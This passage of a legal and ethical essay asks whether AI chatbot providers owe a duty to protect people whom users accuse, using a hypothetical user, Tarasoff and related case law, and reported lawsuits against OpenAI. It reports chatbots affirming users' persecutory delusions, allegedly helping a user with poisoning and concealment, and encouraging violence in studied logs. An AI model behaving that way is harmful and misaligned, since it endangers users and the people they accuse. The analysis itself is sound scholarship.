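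Landlords may be the most useful comparison. In Uccello v. Laudenslayer (1975), a case about a tenant's dog that attacked a visiting child, a California appeals court held that a landlord who actually knows a tenant's dog is dangerous, and has the right to end the tenancy, must take reasonable care to protect visitors. The landlord doesn't have to look for dangerous dogs. In Castaneda v. Olsher (2007), however, California's Supreme Court refused to require landlords to turn away tenants they suspected of belonging to gangs, because it feared landlords would reject families over their ethnicity, their clothes or a rumour.

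Courts have been much less willing to find a special relationship online. Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group (2019) concerned a man who used a social site to find a drug dealer and died from heroin laced with fentanyl. A federal appeals court, applying California law, held that the site did not owe him a duty of care just because it had recommended discussion groups and sent him notifications, which the court considered ordinary functions of a website. The man was a user of the site, so an outsider such as Joanne would have had an even weaker claim.

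Paying for a service and relying on it cannot be enough to create a duty to warn, or every utility would have one. A telephone company's customers pay it and may depend on it to reach an ambulance, and it can cut them off. Yet few people think it should have to warn those its customers threaten. It doesn't listen to their calls, and federal law forbids it to monitor calls at random except for mechanical and quality checks.

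### How the provider compares

Neil's provider is more involved than a telephone company. Its model reads each message and writes the replies, which on a social network would come from other users. The company can change how the model responds to him, block a request or close his account, and its automated systems may already be scanning what he writes.

All of this gives the company control over the service but little control over Neil. In this respect it resembles a landlord who can remove a tenant's dog but can't control what the tenant does elsewhere. USA Taekwondo could keep a coach away from the athletes he was abusing by barring him from the sport, but closing Neil's account would not keep him away from his sister.

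Users vary widely in how much they depend on the provider. Someone who asks the chatbot to fix spreadsheets doesn't rely on it for protection. Neil might, by the sixth week, if he has stopped talking to anyone else and uses it every night to decide what is safe to eat. A court could treat that as dependence, although in the UCLA case it was the victim who was dependent and who had a right to protection as a result. Neil's dependence is a better reason for the provider to look after him than to look after Joanne. The Tarasoff court did base a duty to an outsider on a relationship with the patient, but it relied heavily on the therapist's profession.

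OpenAI employs trained reviewers, but they see a transcript and have not agreed to treat anyone. A company that marketed a chatbot as a therapist would find it harder to deny a special relationship, because it would have invited users to rely on the skill that the law associates with clinicians. A company that offers an ordinary assistant does not invite that reliance, even if some people use the assistant as a therapist.

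Together, these comparisons support a modest version of the first premise. When a provider actually knows that a user is dangerous, it is reasonable to expect the provider to use the control it has, for instance by refusing to find Joanne's new address for him. The comparisons give much less support to a general duty to contact her. A court that imposed that duty would be treating the provider as a kind of clinician or creating a new category of special relationship.

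### The argument for extending the duty

Lior wants courts to take that step, within limits. She describes Tarasoff as protecting outsiders when someone has special knowledge of the risk posed by a person they bear a particular responsibility for, and she thinks the idea could extend to AI companies and their users. The comparison depends largely on whether a company bears such a responsibility for its users, which is the point in dispute.

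The difficulty is plainer in Lior's article for general readers, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, where she puts the logic of Tarasoff more simply. She writes that the law may require you to act if you know of a serious threat and are in a position to do something about it. That is an attractive moral principle, but it isn't quite what the court held, because the principle would also have covered the campus police.

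Her practical arguments are stronger. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional confidence, whereas American law puts much weaker confidentiality obligations on AI companies. Many of these companies already have automated systems that flag worrying conversations, and some have staff who review them. A duty to protect would also let a court ask the ordinary question of whether the company acted carefully, without first having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective "product". Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether the strict rules for defective products apply to language models at all.

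The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies which collect people's data and invite their trust should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to users, like those doctors and lawyers have to their clients. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that such loyalty would conflict with the companies' duties to shareholders and with advertising-based businesses. Lior notes that the concept has not been widely adopted. Even if it were, it might not help Joanne much, because a fiduciary's first loyalty would be to Neil and would include keeping his secrets. The law would still need an exception for dangerous users, like the one it made for dangerous patients.

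Another worry is that company reviewers usually lack training in judging dangerousness, which even trained therapists do not do very well. This worry underlies Ryan Calo's hesitation about applying the therapist's rule to chatbots, and Lior shares it to some extent. She also points out that a therapist sees dozens of patients, while a chatbot may have hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence without meaning to commit any. She therefore proposes a narrow duty that would arise only when an automated system has flagged a user's behaviour and people at the company have reviewed it.

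### What the provider could do for Joanne

A duty of reasonable care does not require the provider to succeed, but the provider must be able to do something useful. OpenAI's referrals to the police show that at least one provider can pass a case on. A chatbot company still has weaker options than a therapist, because it can't change Neil's prescription or expect him at an appointment next week.

Closing an account can also leave the company unable to see what the user does next. OpenAI banned the person who later carried out the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), she opened a second account, which the company says it did not know about until after the attack. OpenAI has also told a court that she complained about its newer updates, said she would use another company's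 model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. The company offers this as evidence that its safeguards had become stricter, but it also shows how easily a determined user can go elsewhere.

Lior's example of a company that might have done more is Google. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself after what his father's lawsuit describes as a romantic relationship with the Gemini chatbot. According to the suit, Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Restricting access makes sense if the conversations are causing the danger, as the suit alleges. In Neil's case it might help if the chatbot has been agreeing with him about the tea, but it would help less if he has already made up his mind.

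Warning Joanne directly would be difficult. The provider knows her first name and that she used to live with Neil, but she has moved, and Neil is asking where. A company that searched for her would need to be sure it had found the right Joanne. The police could trace her more reliably, but they might speak to the dangerous person, find him calm and leave, as they did in Poddar's case. The fourth premise is therefore true in a limited sense. The provider can act alone in refusing to help Neil, but for nearly everything else it would have to rely on someone with more information and power.

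### Reasons of public policy

If Joanne got past the first step in California, a court would turn to the Rowland factors. It would apply them to a whole class of cases, asking what would happen if every provider owed this duty, not just whether Neil's provider should have acted.

Some of the factors favour Joanne. A company whose reviewers have read a credible threat and done nothing is open to moral blame, and a duty would give it a reason to act next time. The largest providers can afford insurance or bear the cost themselves. The company's silence is less directly connected to the injury, because Neil would have to choose to attack Joanne, but the same was true of Poddar.

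The burden on the community is the main reason for doubt. Lior accepts that a duty could produce many false positives and encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that governments could then use what the companies collected. She argues that weak digital privacy law makes a duty easier to justify. That weakness does remove the kind of legal obstacle the Texas court relied on in Thapar's case. But users may confide in a chatbot whether or not a statute protects them, and exposure is no less harmful because the law has been slow to recognise the harm.

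A duty might also have the opposite effect and lead companies to review fewer conversations. If liability begins when a person reviews a conversation, the cheapest response is to employ fewer reviewers. American law created a similar incentive in 1995, when a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had let off a rival that did not moderate. Congress passed the law now known as Section 230 the following year, partly so that services would not be punished for moderating. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness in a company that knew serious harm was occurring. Perhaps they would, but that is harder under her own narrow trigger for the duty, which requires a review to have taken place. A legislature could deal with this by requiring a minimum amount of review.

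California's section 43.92 protects psychotherapists but does not mention software companies. If a court extended the 1976 rule to providers without that protection, a company could be liable for a danger it "should have" recognised when a psychotherapist with the same information would be immune. It would be strange to ask more of a company's reviewers than of a psychiatrist, so a court that extended the duty would have good reason to adopt the statute's requirement of a serious threat as well, and Joanne's claim would then fail.

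### The arguments in court

American judges are now considering these questions in two groups of lawsuits. Vandana Joshi's husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of two people killed in the Florida State University shooting. She sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026 for negligence, defective design and wrongful death, among other claims. She alleges that ChatGPT identified the gunman's weapons from photographs, reinforced his beliefs, and failed to flag the conversations for human review (News4JAX, 2026). OpenAI has denied wrongdoing and argues in its motion to dismiss that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

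Joshi answered publicly that "OpenAI knew this would happen" because it had happened before (Fortune, 2026). Joshi means that some user was bound to do this eventually, while OpenAI means that it did not know about this user. Knowledge of the general risk might support a claim that the company designed ChatGPT carelessly, but a duty to warn somebody requires knowledge of a particular danger. If no one at OpenAI had reviewed the gunman's conversations, Lior's narrow duty would not have applied either.

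Arguing from Tarasoff is also difficult in Florida. In Boynton v. Burglass (1991), a Florida appeals court declined to adopt the duty, partly because a psychiatrist has little control over a voluntary outpatient. The state's legislature has since required psychiatrists to tell the police about certain specific threats, but the statute does not mention chatbots.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, their families and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI in California. Their suits come closer to Lior's proposal because OpenAI's staff reviewed the shooter's first account. In early December 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that it does not have the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person", according to TechCrunch's report of the motion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*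 (2026).

That wording closely follows section 43.92, and it lets OpenAI argue both that it is not a psychotherapist and that even a psychotherapist would have owed no duty on these facts. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim in its motion that the shooter's more than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that her last conversation with ChatGPT, on the day of the attack, was titled "School Shooting Timing". If so, the danger may have been plain by then even though no victim was named. Neil, by contrast, has named Joanne but threatened nobody.

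The plaintiffs' main reply to the claim of no duty is that OpenAI's own people saw the danger. British Columbia's complaint alleges that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, much as Powelson overruled Moore. This is good evidence on whether OpenAI knew enough to act, but it doesn't settle whether the company had a special relationship with the shooter, as Powelson's clinic plainly had with Poddar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police, but his apology doesn't show that the law required the company to alert them.

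### Free speech and Section 230

Providers have two other defences that could end a case before a judge reaches the question of duty. One is that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has told the court OpenAI cannot use the amendment to shield its conduct. In May 2025 another federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. The defence fits best when the complaint is about what the chatbot told the user and poorly when the company is accused of saying nothing to the victim, although a company might object to a law that forced it to speak.

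Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. According to Particle News, OpenAI invoked it in November 2025 against the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself. It is unclear whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies, because the company's own model writes them. Neil's messages do come from someone else, but failing to warn Joanne about them may not count as publishing. In Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), a woman sued a networking site for models, alleging that it knew two men were using it to find women to rape and did not warn its members. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anything its users had posted. The court did not decide whether the site owed her a warning.

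### No ruling on duty yet

No judge has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn in either the Florida State or the Tumbler Ridge litigation. The most recent Tumbler Ridge ruling, on 3 December 2026, concerned how much of the shooter's chat record the public could see, and the court is scheduled to hear OpenAI's motion on 11 February 2027. In April another federal judge refused to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself after using ChatGPT, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the judge decided only whether the case could run alongside similar ones in state court.

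The U.S. court may never answer this question under California law, because OpenAI has also argued that the suits belong in British Columbia. OpenAI considers the courts there better suited to questions about local policing, mental health treatment and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Canadian judges would probably start from Childs v. Desormeaux (2006), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to a teenager whom a drunken guest had injured on the road. The court distinguished the hosts from a bar, which profits from selling drink and can be liable to other road users. It also said that a business may have a duty to act when its work carries an implied responsibility to the public. The families would presumably argue that selling access to a chatbot is more like running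 a bar than giving a party.

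## Duties that need no special relationship

OpenAI's reply that it is not a psychotherapist answers only claims that depend on a special relationship. A driver who runs over a stranger can't escape liability by pointing out that they had never met. Most people also think that someone who sees a toddler face down in a paddling pool should lift her out, even if she is a stranger. The provider might owe Joanne something on similar grounds, either because its chatbot made her less safe or because it could easily help her.

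### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Lawyers call the driver's fault misfeasance (conduct that makes someone else worse off) and a bystander's inaction nonfeasance. Under the third Restatement of Torts, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily have to take reasonable care. The traditional rule that nobody has to act applies only to people who did not create the risk. Under the Restatement, conduct can also be careless because it foreseeably leads a third person to do something wrong.

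California's best-known example is Weirum v. RKO General (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to reach him and forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the man inside. The station had no relationship with him and did not control the teenagers, but the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it because its broadcasts had encouraged the race. The court also rejected the station's free speech defence. Later California decisions refused to apply the case to a television film and to rock songs that had allegedly inspired violence or suicide. But an AI's replies to one man about his sister seem more like the station's urging than like a film or song.

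If the chatbot has made Neil more dangerous, Joanne can get past the first step of California's test without showing a special relationship, but she could still lose at the second. In Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks (2023), a woman became severely ill with COVID-19 after her husband allegedly caught it through his employer's carelessness. The Supreme Court of California accepted that she needed no special relationship, because she accused the employer of creating the risk. It still rejected the duty because it feared the burden of making every employer liable to every worker's household. A chatbot provider might similarly object to being liable to everyone its users accuse, though it has far more control over what its model writes than an employer has over the spread of a virus.

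It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot has done something or failed to do something. Telling Neil that Joanne's move looks like a confession is plainly an act. Six weeks of replies that never suggest a doctor look more like an omission. But the law treats a driver's failure to brake as careless driving, because the driver had already set the car in motion. The provider likewise chose to have its model converse with Neil, so a court could ask whether the provider conducted the conversation carefully. Joanne would still have to show that the conversation increased the danger, and a bland chatbot might have made no difference.

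Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* quotes the law professor Robin Feldman, who asks whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers and participants. A library that lends Neil a book on poisons contributes very little to any harm he does, much less than someone who has heard his suspicions every night and tells him he is right.

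### What ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived in Greenwich, Connecticut, with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker. According to the police, he beat and strangled her and then killed himself in early August 2025. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* dates the deaths to 3 August and reports that police found the bodies two days later, after a neighbour asked for a welfare check. The Daily Journal gives 5 August, the day Courthouse News says the bodies were found.

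Soelberg had posted several hours of videos on YouTube in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that the videos show the chatbot assuring him that he was not mentally ill, agreeing that people were conspiring against him, and telling him he had a divine purpose. It also affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device, that his mother was monitoring him, and that she and a friend had put psychedelics in his car's air vents to poison him.

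First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025. It was the first wrongful death suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. A blinking printer in Adams's home office had disturbed Soelberg, and the bank alleges that ChatGPT told him it was "not just a printer" and that Adams knew it was part of the conspiracy. When Soelberg brought up the car vents, ChatGPT allegedly described the incident as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. The bank also claims that ChatGPT listed more than ten attempts on his life and praised his skill in surviving them.

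On this account, Soelberg came up with the suspicion about the vents himself, and ChatGPT enlarged it. That could be enough for a claim based on contribution, since the radio station in Weirum was held liable for encouraging its listeners to drive recklessly.

The videos are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, although Soelberg chose what to film, but much weaker evidence that its replies led to the killing. The conversations he made public contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, and the bank says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full history. Without it, nobody outside the company can check the bank's claim that ChatGPT never suggested he talk to a mental health professional. The bank describes Soelberg as already unstable when he came to ChatGPT, so it will have to show that the chatbot made him more dangerous than he would otherwise have been.

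The bank blames OpenAI's decisions as well as the conversations. It alleges that when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, in May 2024, the company instructed it not to challenge users' false premises, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch a day before Google. In its public response, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and listed improvements to ChatGPT, but did not address the allegations.

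Adams never used ChatGPT, which would be a serious problem for a claim based on a special relationship but matters less here. Since Elmore v. American Motors (1969), California has allowed bystanders to sue the maker of a defective product that injures them, partly because they never had a chance to inspect it. The bank similarly argues that Adams could not protect herself "from a danger she could not see". The bank would still have to persuade the court that ChatGPT counts as a product.

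### The two estates' lawsuits

Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI separately in federal court on 29 December 2025. The estate's administrator, Emily Lyons, alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg that his mother was trying to kill him, and that the murder and suicide would not have happened without his "relationship" with the chatbot. The estates of the killer and his victim bring the same legal claims against OpenAI, though the bank's suit centres on Adams's death and Lyons's on Soelberg's suicide.

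OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the bank's case in state court. Federal judges may do so on those grounds only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes his reasons. He wrote that whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way. He added that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew or should have known, and that the risk to Soelberg may have differed from the risk to his mother.

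Seeborg drew the distinction only to explain why two lawsuits could run side by side, but it matters for named persons because proof that a company knew its chatbot could harm vulnerable users would not automatically prove that it knew about the danger to the people those users accuse. In these suits, "failure to warn" means a manufacturer's failure to disclose the dangers of its product, so neither estate has to argue that OpenAI should have telephoned Adams. Seeborg did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective, whether it contributed to either death, or whether OpenAI owed Adams any care.

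### A husband's suit in North Carolina

People who survived have brought similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a stalking victim's suit in California. In November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI over his wife's conversations with ChatGPT. He lists nine causes of action against the company and Altman, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026).

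Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him* reports Gates's claim that his wife used ChatGPT for work and household questions before she turned to it about their marriage. He alleges that it fed her delusions that he was spying on her and planned to leave her and her children with nothing. She then allegedly asked about a poisonous plant, saying he might feed it to her. Screenshots in the court file reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much could kill and how someone might disguise it. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect the plant, ChatGPT told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

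Gates had fallen violently ill from an unknown cause. Months later, in September 2025, he found a handwritten list of substances and doses, some marked "lethal", with a reminder at the top to clear all conversations. His wife faced charges of attempted murder and food contamination, but prosecutors dropped them in April 2026 for lack of evidence. No court has found that she poisoned him or that her beliefs about him were delusions. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police.

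The Adams case is mostly about encouragement, whereas Gates also accuses ChatGPT of supplying the means. This makes Gates's argument about contribution stronger in one respect, because it doesn't depend on whether his wife's fears were justified. A woman who really thought her husband was poisoning her would need to know the symptoms, how to get tested and whom to call, but not how to disguise poison. Similarly, a chatbot can tell Neil which tests a doctor might order without knowing whether Joanne has tampered with his tea, but it has no good reason to tell him how to poison her.

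### How chatbots replied to violent messages

Lawsuits draw attention to the conversations that ended worst. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied a somewhat wider set of conversations, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came from a support group, and others had featured in news stories. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing violent thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label the messages. Two of the researchers then read every message labelled as a user's violent thoughts and confirmed 82.

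The researchers measured how the chatbot responded over the next three messages. It discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. (One passage in a preprint of the study gives 17% for encouraging or facilitating, but the preprint's chart and the researchers' later summary both support the higher figure.) In at least half the cases, it did neither. It acknowledged the user's anger or other feelings in 59.6% of cases, which is not necessarily a fault, since a good therapist might do that before trying to calm someone down.

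One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. A person who gave a friend that answer would be adding to the danger by any ordinary standard.

The percentages are uncertain. A third of 82 is only about 27 messages, and a language model labelled the chatbot's replies without a person checking each one. A single participant supplied almost a third of all the messages in the study. Futurism reported that Jared Moore, the lead researcher, called the violent exchanges "edge cases" within the group. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, so the rate of encouragement among ordinary users is probably much lower.

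The logs are also an imperfect guide to people like Neil. The most common themes were pseudoscientific theories and the chatbot's sentience, and only three of the 19 participants stood out for feeling watched. Of the messages whose model the researchers could identify, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced in August 2025. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of such conversations to a range of models. All of them facilitated harm less often than the original chatbots had, but all still showed some delusion-linked behaviour.

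Even so, a provider can no longer plausibly call this kind of failure unforeseeable, because the researchers have published evidence of chatbots repeatedly encouraging real people who were talking about violence. In a case based on contribution, that evidence bears directly on what a careful company should now guard against.

### The argument from easy rescue

Suppose Neil's chatbot has recommended a blood test and has never agreed that Joanne is poisoning him. The provider has probably added nothing to the danger, so any argument that it owes Joanne protection must show that even a complete stranger would owe it to her.

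The philosopher Peter Singer gave the standard example in 1972. If you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning, you ought to wade in, even though you will muddy your clothes. Applied to Joanne, the argument has four premises:

1. Joanne is at risk of serious harm.
2. The provider could reduce the risk at small cost.
3. The provider knows both of these things.
4. Anyone who knows that they can prevent serious harm at small cost ought to do so.

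The child will drown if nobody helps, whereas Joanne may be in no danger. This difference weakens the first premise without defeating it. If you saw a loose slate hanging over a pavement, you would warn the people below even though it would probably miss them. But the less likely a harm is, the less we can justify doing to prevent it, so a risk that easily justifies shouting a warning may not justify closing the street.

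The second premise has a deeper problem, which is that our duty to make small sacrifices for others doesn't show that we may impose large ones on somebody else. Singer's passer-by muddies his own clothes. Calling the police might take a few minutes of a reviewer's time at the provider, but it could bring officers to Neil's door when he already believes that his sister is trying to kill him. He might be hospitalised against his will or lose his job. He can hardly complain if he is about to attack Joanne, but if he isn't, he bears most of the harm of the rescue.

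Scale also matters, because a person might pass one drowning child in a lifetime, while a large provider may handle many worrying conversations every day, and the small burdens of helping add up. That is a reason to start with measures that require little each time, such as changing how the model replies. It is a weak excuse for doing nothing, because the provider also earns its revenue from that scale.

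As for knowledge, it is odd to say that a company knows what is on its servers if no employee has read it. A passer-by who never looked at the pond has not ignored a drowning child. We would still blame him if he kept his eyes shut to avoid getting wet, but a provider that looks harder also reads more of its users' private conversations. The objection is much weaker against duties about the chatbot's replies. When Neil asks for Joanne's address, his accusations may be in the conversation the model is processing, and the provider can train the model to take them into account without any employee reading them.

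Some libertarians reject the fourth premise because they think people who do no harm are entitled not to get involved, though few of us believe this about the pond case. A more practical objection is that the provider is only one of several bystanders, and Neil's mother or a friend may be better placed to help. This would be a good objection if his mother or friend knew what the provider's records contain, but Neil may have told nobody else that he is looking for Joanne's flat.

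### Easy rescue in American and German law

American courts have mostly declined to enforce this duty. In Yania v. Bigan (1959), a Pennsylvania mine operator allegedly taunted a visitor into jumping into a deep trench full of water, then watched him drown. The state's Supreme Court held that the operator had no duty to rescue him. It also held that the operator was not liable for the taunts, because the visitor was an adult in full possession of his faculties. The court suggested that the answer might have differed for a child or someone with a mental impairment. A few states have since departed from this rule. Vermont requires people to give reasonable help to someone they know is in grave physical danger if they can do so safely, though the maximum fine for failing to help is $100.

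The usual defence of the American rule is that nobody can say where a duty to rescue would stop. Thomas Macaulay, who drafted a criminal code for British India in the 1830s, imagined a surgeon in Calcutta who was the only person able to save a patient in Meerut, hundreds of miles away. Macaulay thought it absurd to treat the surgeon as a murderer for refusing to go. This is a good argument against a general duty to save lives at any distance, but not against a narrower duty to make a phone call.

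German law contains a duty of that narrower kind. Section 138 of the Criminal Code applies to anyone who has credible information about certain planned crimes, including murder, while there is still time to prevent them. A person who fails to tell the authorities or the intended victim in time can go to prison for up to five years. Someone who prevents the crime in another way escapes punishment. Doctors and psychotherapists who have seriously tried to prevent a patient's planned crime may sometimes keep it secret, but not if the crime is murder. Under this rule, the stranger who overheard Poddar on the bus and believed him would have had to speak up. Poddar's therapist might have satisfied it by reporting him to the police.

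Neil's messages would probably not trigger the German duty. He has accused Joanne and asked where she lives, but he has not revealed a plan to kill her. If he wrote that he would kill her on Saturday, a reviewer who believed him would have to act. The duty would fall on that employee, because German criminal law punishes individuals and not companies. There would be no offence if nobody had read the message.

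European Union law requires less certainty. Under the Digital Services Act, companies that host users' information must promptly notify the police once they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It is less clear whether this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot.

### What the provider would owe Joanne

The provider has a strong reason not to endorse Neil's accusation, because doing so could contribute to harm. The model cannot verify whether Joanne has put anything in his tea, so it shouldn't tell him that she has, or that her moving out amounts to a confession. It can still take his fear seriously by suggesting a doctor, a blood test or, if there is real evidence of poison, the police. If Joanne is poisoning him, that advice will help him more than agreement would.

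The provider should also not help Neil find Joanne. In Remsburg v. Docusearch (2003), an online information broker had sold Amy Boyer's workplace address to a man who then drove there and shot her dead. New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that a broker must take reasonable care towards the person whose details it sells, because stalking is a foreseeable result. The broker had no special relationship with Boyer. Neil's provider would have less excuse than a broker who knew nothing about its customer's motives, because Neil has spent six weeks explaining his. The same reasoning applies to helping Neil with a confrontation, such as by working out when Joanne will be alone. Refusing might inconvenience a brother who innocently wanted to forward her post, but he could ask a relative to pass it on.

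If the chatbot has already agreed with Neil, silence may not be enough. Under the third Restatement, someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if that conduct was blameless at the time. For example, a golfer who hits a ball towards an empty green and then sees somebody step into its path has to shout. A provider would begin by having the chatbot withdraw what it said and explain that it had no basis for saying it. The provider might also have to correct stored information. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT's memory features deepened his psychosis by accumulating earlier conversations. In Neil's case, a saved note that Joanne is a poisoner could carry the accusation into every new chat.

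Repair is doubtful to work, since Neil might decide that Joanne had influenced the company as well. But the golfer shouts to warn the person in danger, and a provider that contributed to the danger could in principle have to do the same. The first Tarasoff opinion reasoned this way about the failed attempt to confine Poddar. If a provider discovered that its chatbot had spent weeks persuading Neil of Joanne's guilt, and that he was now threatening her, it would have a much better reason to alert her or the police than a company that had only stored his messages.

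The duty of easy rescue requires less of the provider, but it applies even when the chatbot has done nothing wrong. It supports the same refusals, which take almost no effort, and encouraging Neil to see a doctor. It supports calling the police only when the danger is credible enough to justify the harm the call could do to him, which is hard to show from the messages he has sent so far.

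## When a belief about a named person amounts to a danger

Neil has accused Joanne of poisoning him, and he is plainly afraid of her. Another user might write that he is furious with his sister, that he wishes she were dead, or that he will be waiting outside her flat on Saturday. An accusation, fear, anger, a wish for harm and a plan are five different things, although a single message can contain all of them. They are not a fixed sequence of stages, because most frightened or angry people never plan anything, and some attackers give no sign of a wish or a plan beforehand.

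### What courts and threat assessors count as a threat

American courts look for a stated intention. In Virginia v. Black (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect "true threats", which are statements meant to convey a serious intention to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. "Joanne is poisoning me", "I'm terrified of her" and "I hate her" don't express an intention to do anything. A wish usually falls short too. In Watts v. United States (1969), the Court threw out the conviction of a young man who had told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court treated this as crude political exaggeration. "I hope Joanne chokes" is probably only a wish, but "I'm going round there on Saturday to make her pay" describes a plan and could be a threat.

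A person who tells only a confidant about a plan to kill may not have committed the crime of threatening someone. In People v. Felix (2001), a California appeals court reversed a man's conviction for threatening his former girlfriend because he had confided in a psychologist and had not meant the words to reach her. Neil might confide in a chatbot in the same way. But a therapist loses immunity under section 43.92 when a patient confides a serious threat. Because a duty to protect depends on the danger to the victim rather than on whether the speaker should be punished, a provider that waited until a user had committed a crime would often act too late.

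Threat assessors, the psychologists and police officers who judge whether someone is preparing an attack, give less weight to the wording. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil's study for the Secret Service covered 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent public figures in the United States since 1949. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Fein and Vossekuil therefore distinguished between making a threat and posing one. Many of the 83 had told someone else what they had in mind or written it in a diary. Assessors call this leakage, and a user could easily do the same in a conversation with a chatbot.

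Assessors look mainly at what a person is doing, such as becoming preoccupied with one individual, finding out where she lives, buying a weapon, or starting to talk as if he had no other way out. By this standard, Neil's request for Joanne's new address is more worrying than an outburst about hating her would be. People who attack presidents are an unusual group, though, and a threat from a former partner deserves more weight than one from a stranger.

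### Why a believer may attack without a threat

Someone with a persecutory belief thinks he is under attack. If he strikes, he will probably regard it as self-defence, so he has little reason to warn the person he fears.

Daniel M'Naghten, a Scottish wood-turner, believed in the early 1840s that the Tories were having him followed. He complained to the Glasgow police and a member of Parliament, as a real victim might. In January 1843 he shot and killed Edward Drummond, the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. The officials he complained to had heard him make an accusation and ask for help, but had not heard a threat. DeMeerleer's psychiatrist had no threat to act on either, and the conversations Soelberg made public contained no specific discussion of killing his mother.

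Fear more often leads people to withdraw than to attack. A frightened person who can keep away from the supposed persecutor may never go near them. Neil has so far dealt with his fear by refusing to eat anything he did not buy. His request for his sister's address is troubling partly because it breaks that pattern. He doesn't need to know where she lives to avoid her, unless he is worried about running into her.

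### What the clinical studies found

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether delusions make people violent. *Violence and delusions* (Appelbaum, Robbins and Monahan, 2000) used data from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed 1,136 patients for a year after they left acute psychiatric wards. Earlier work had suggested that two kinds of delusion were especially dangerous, the belief that other people mean to harm the patient and the belief that outside forces control his mind. Appelbaum and colleagues found that neither kind predicted violence. Appelbaum said in a statement carried by Newswise that this was true "even if the content of their delusions is violent". A suspicious attitude that fell short of delusion did predict violence.

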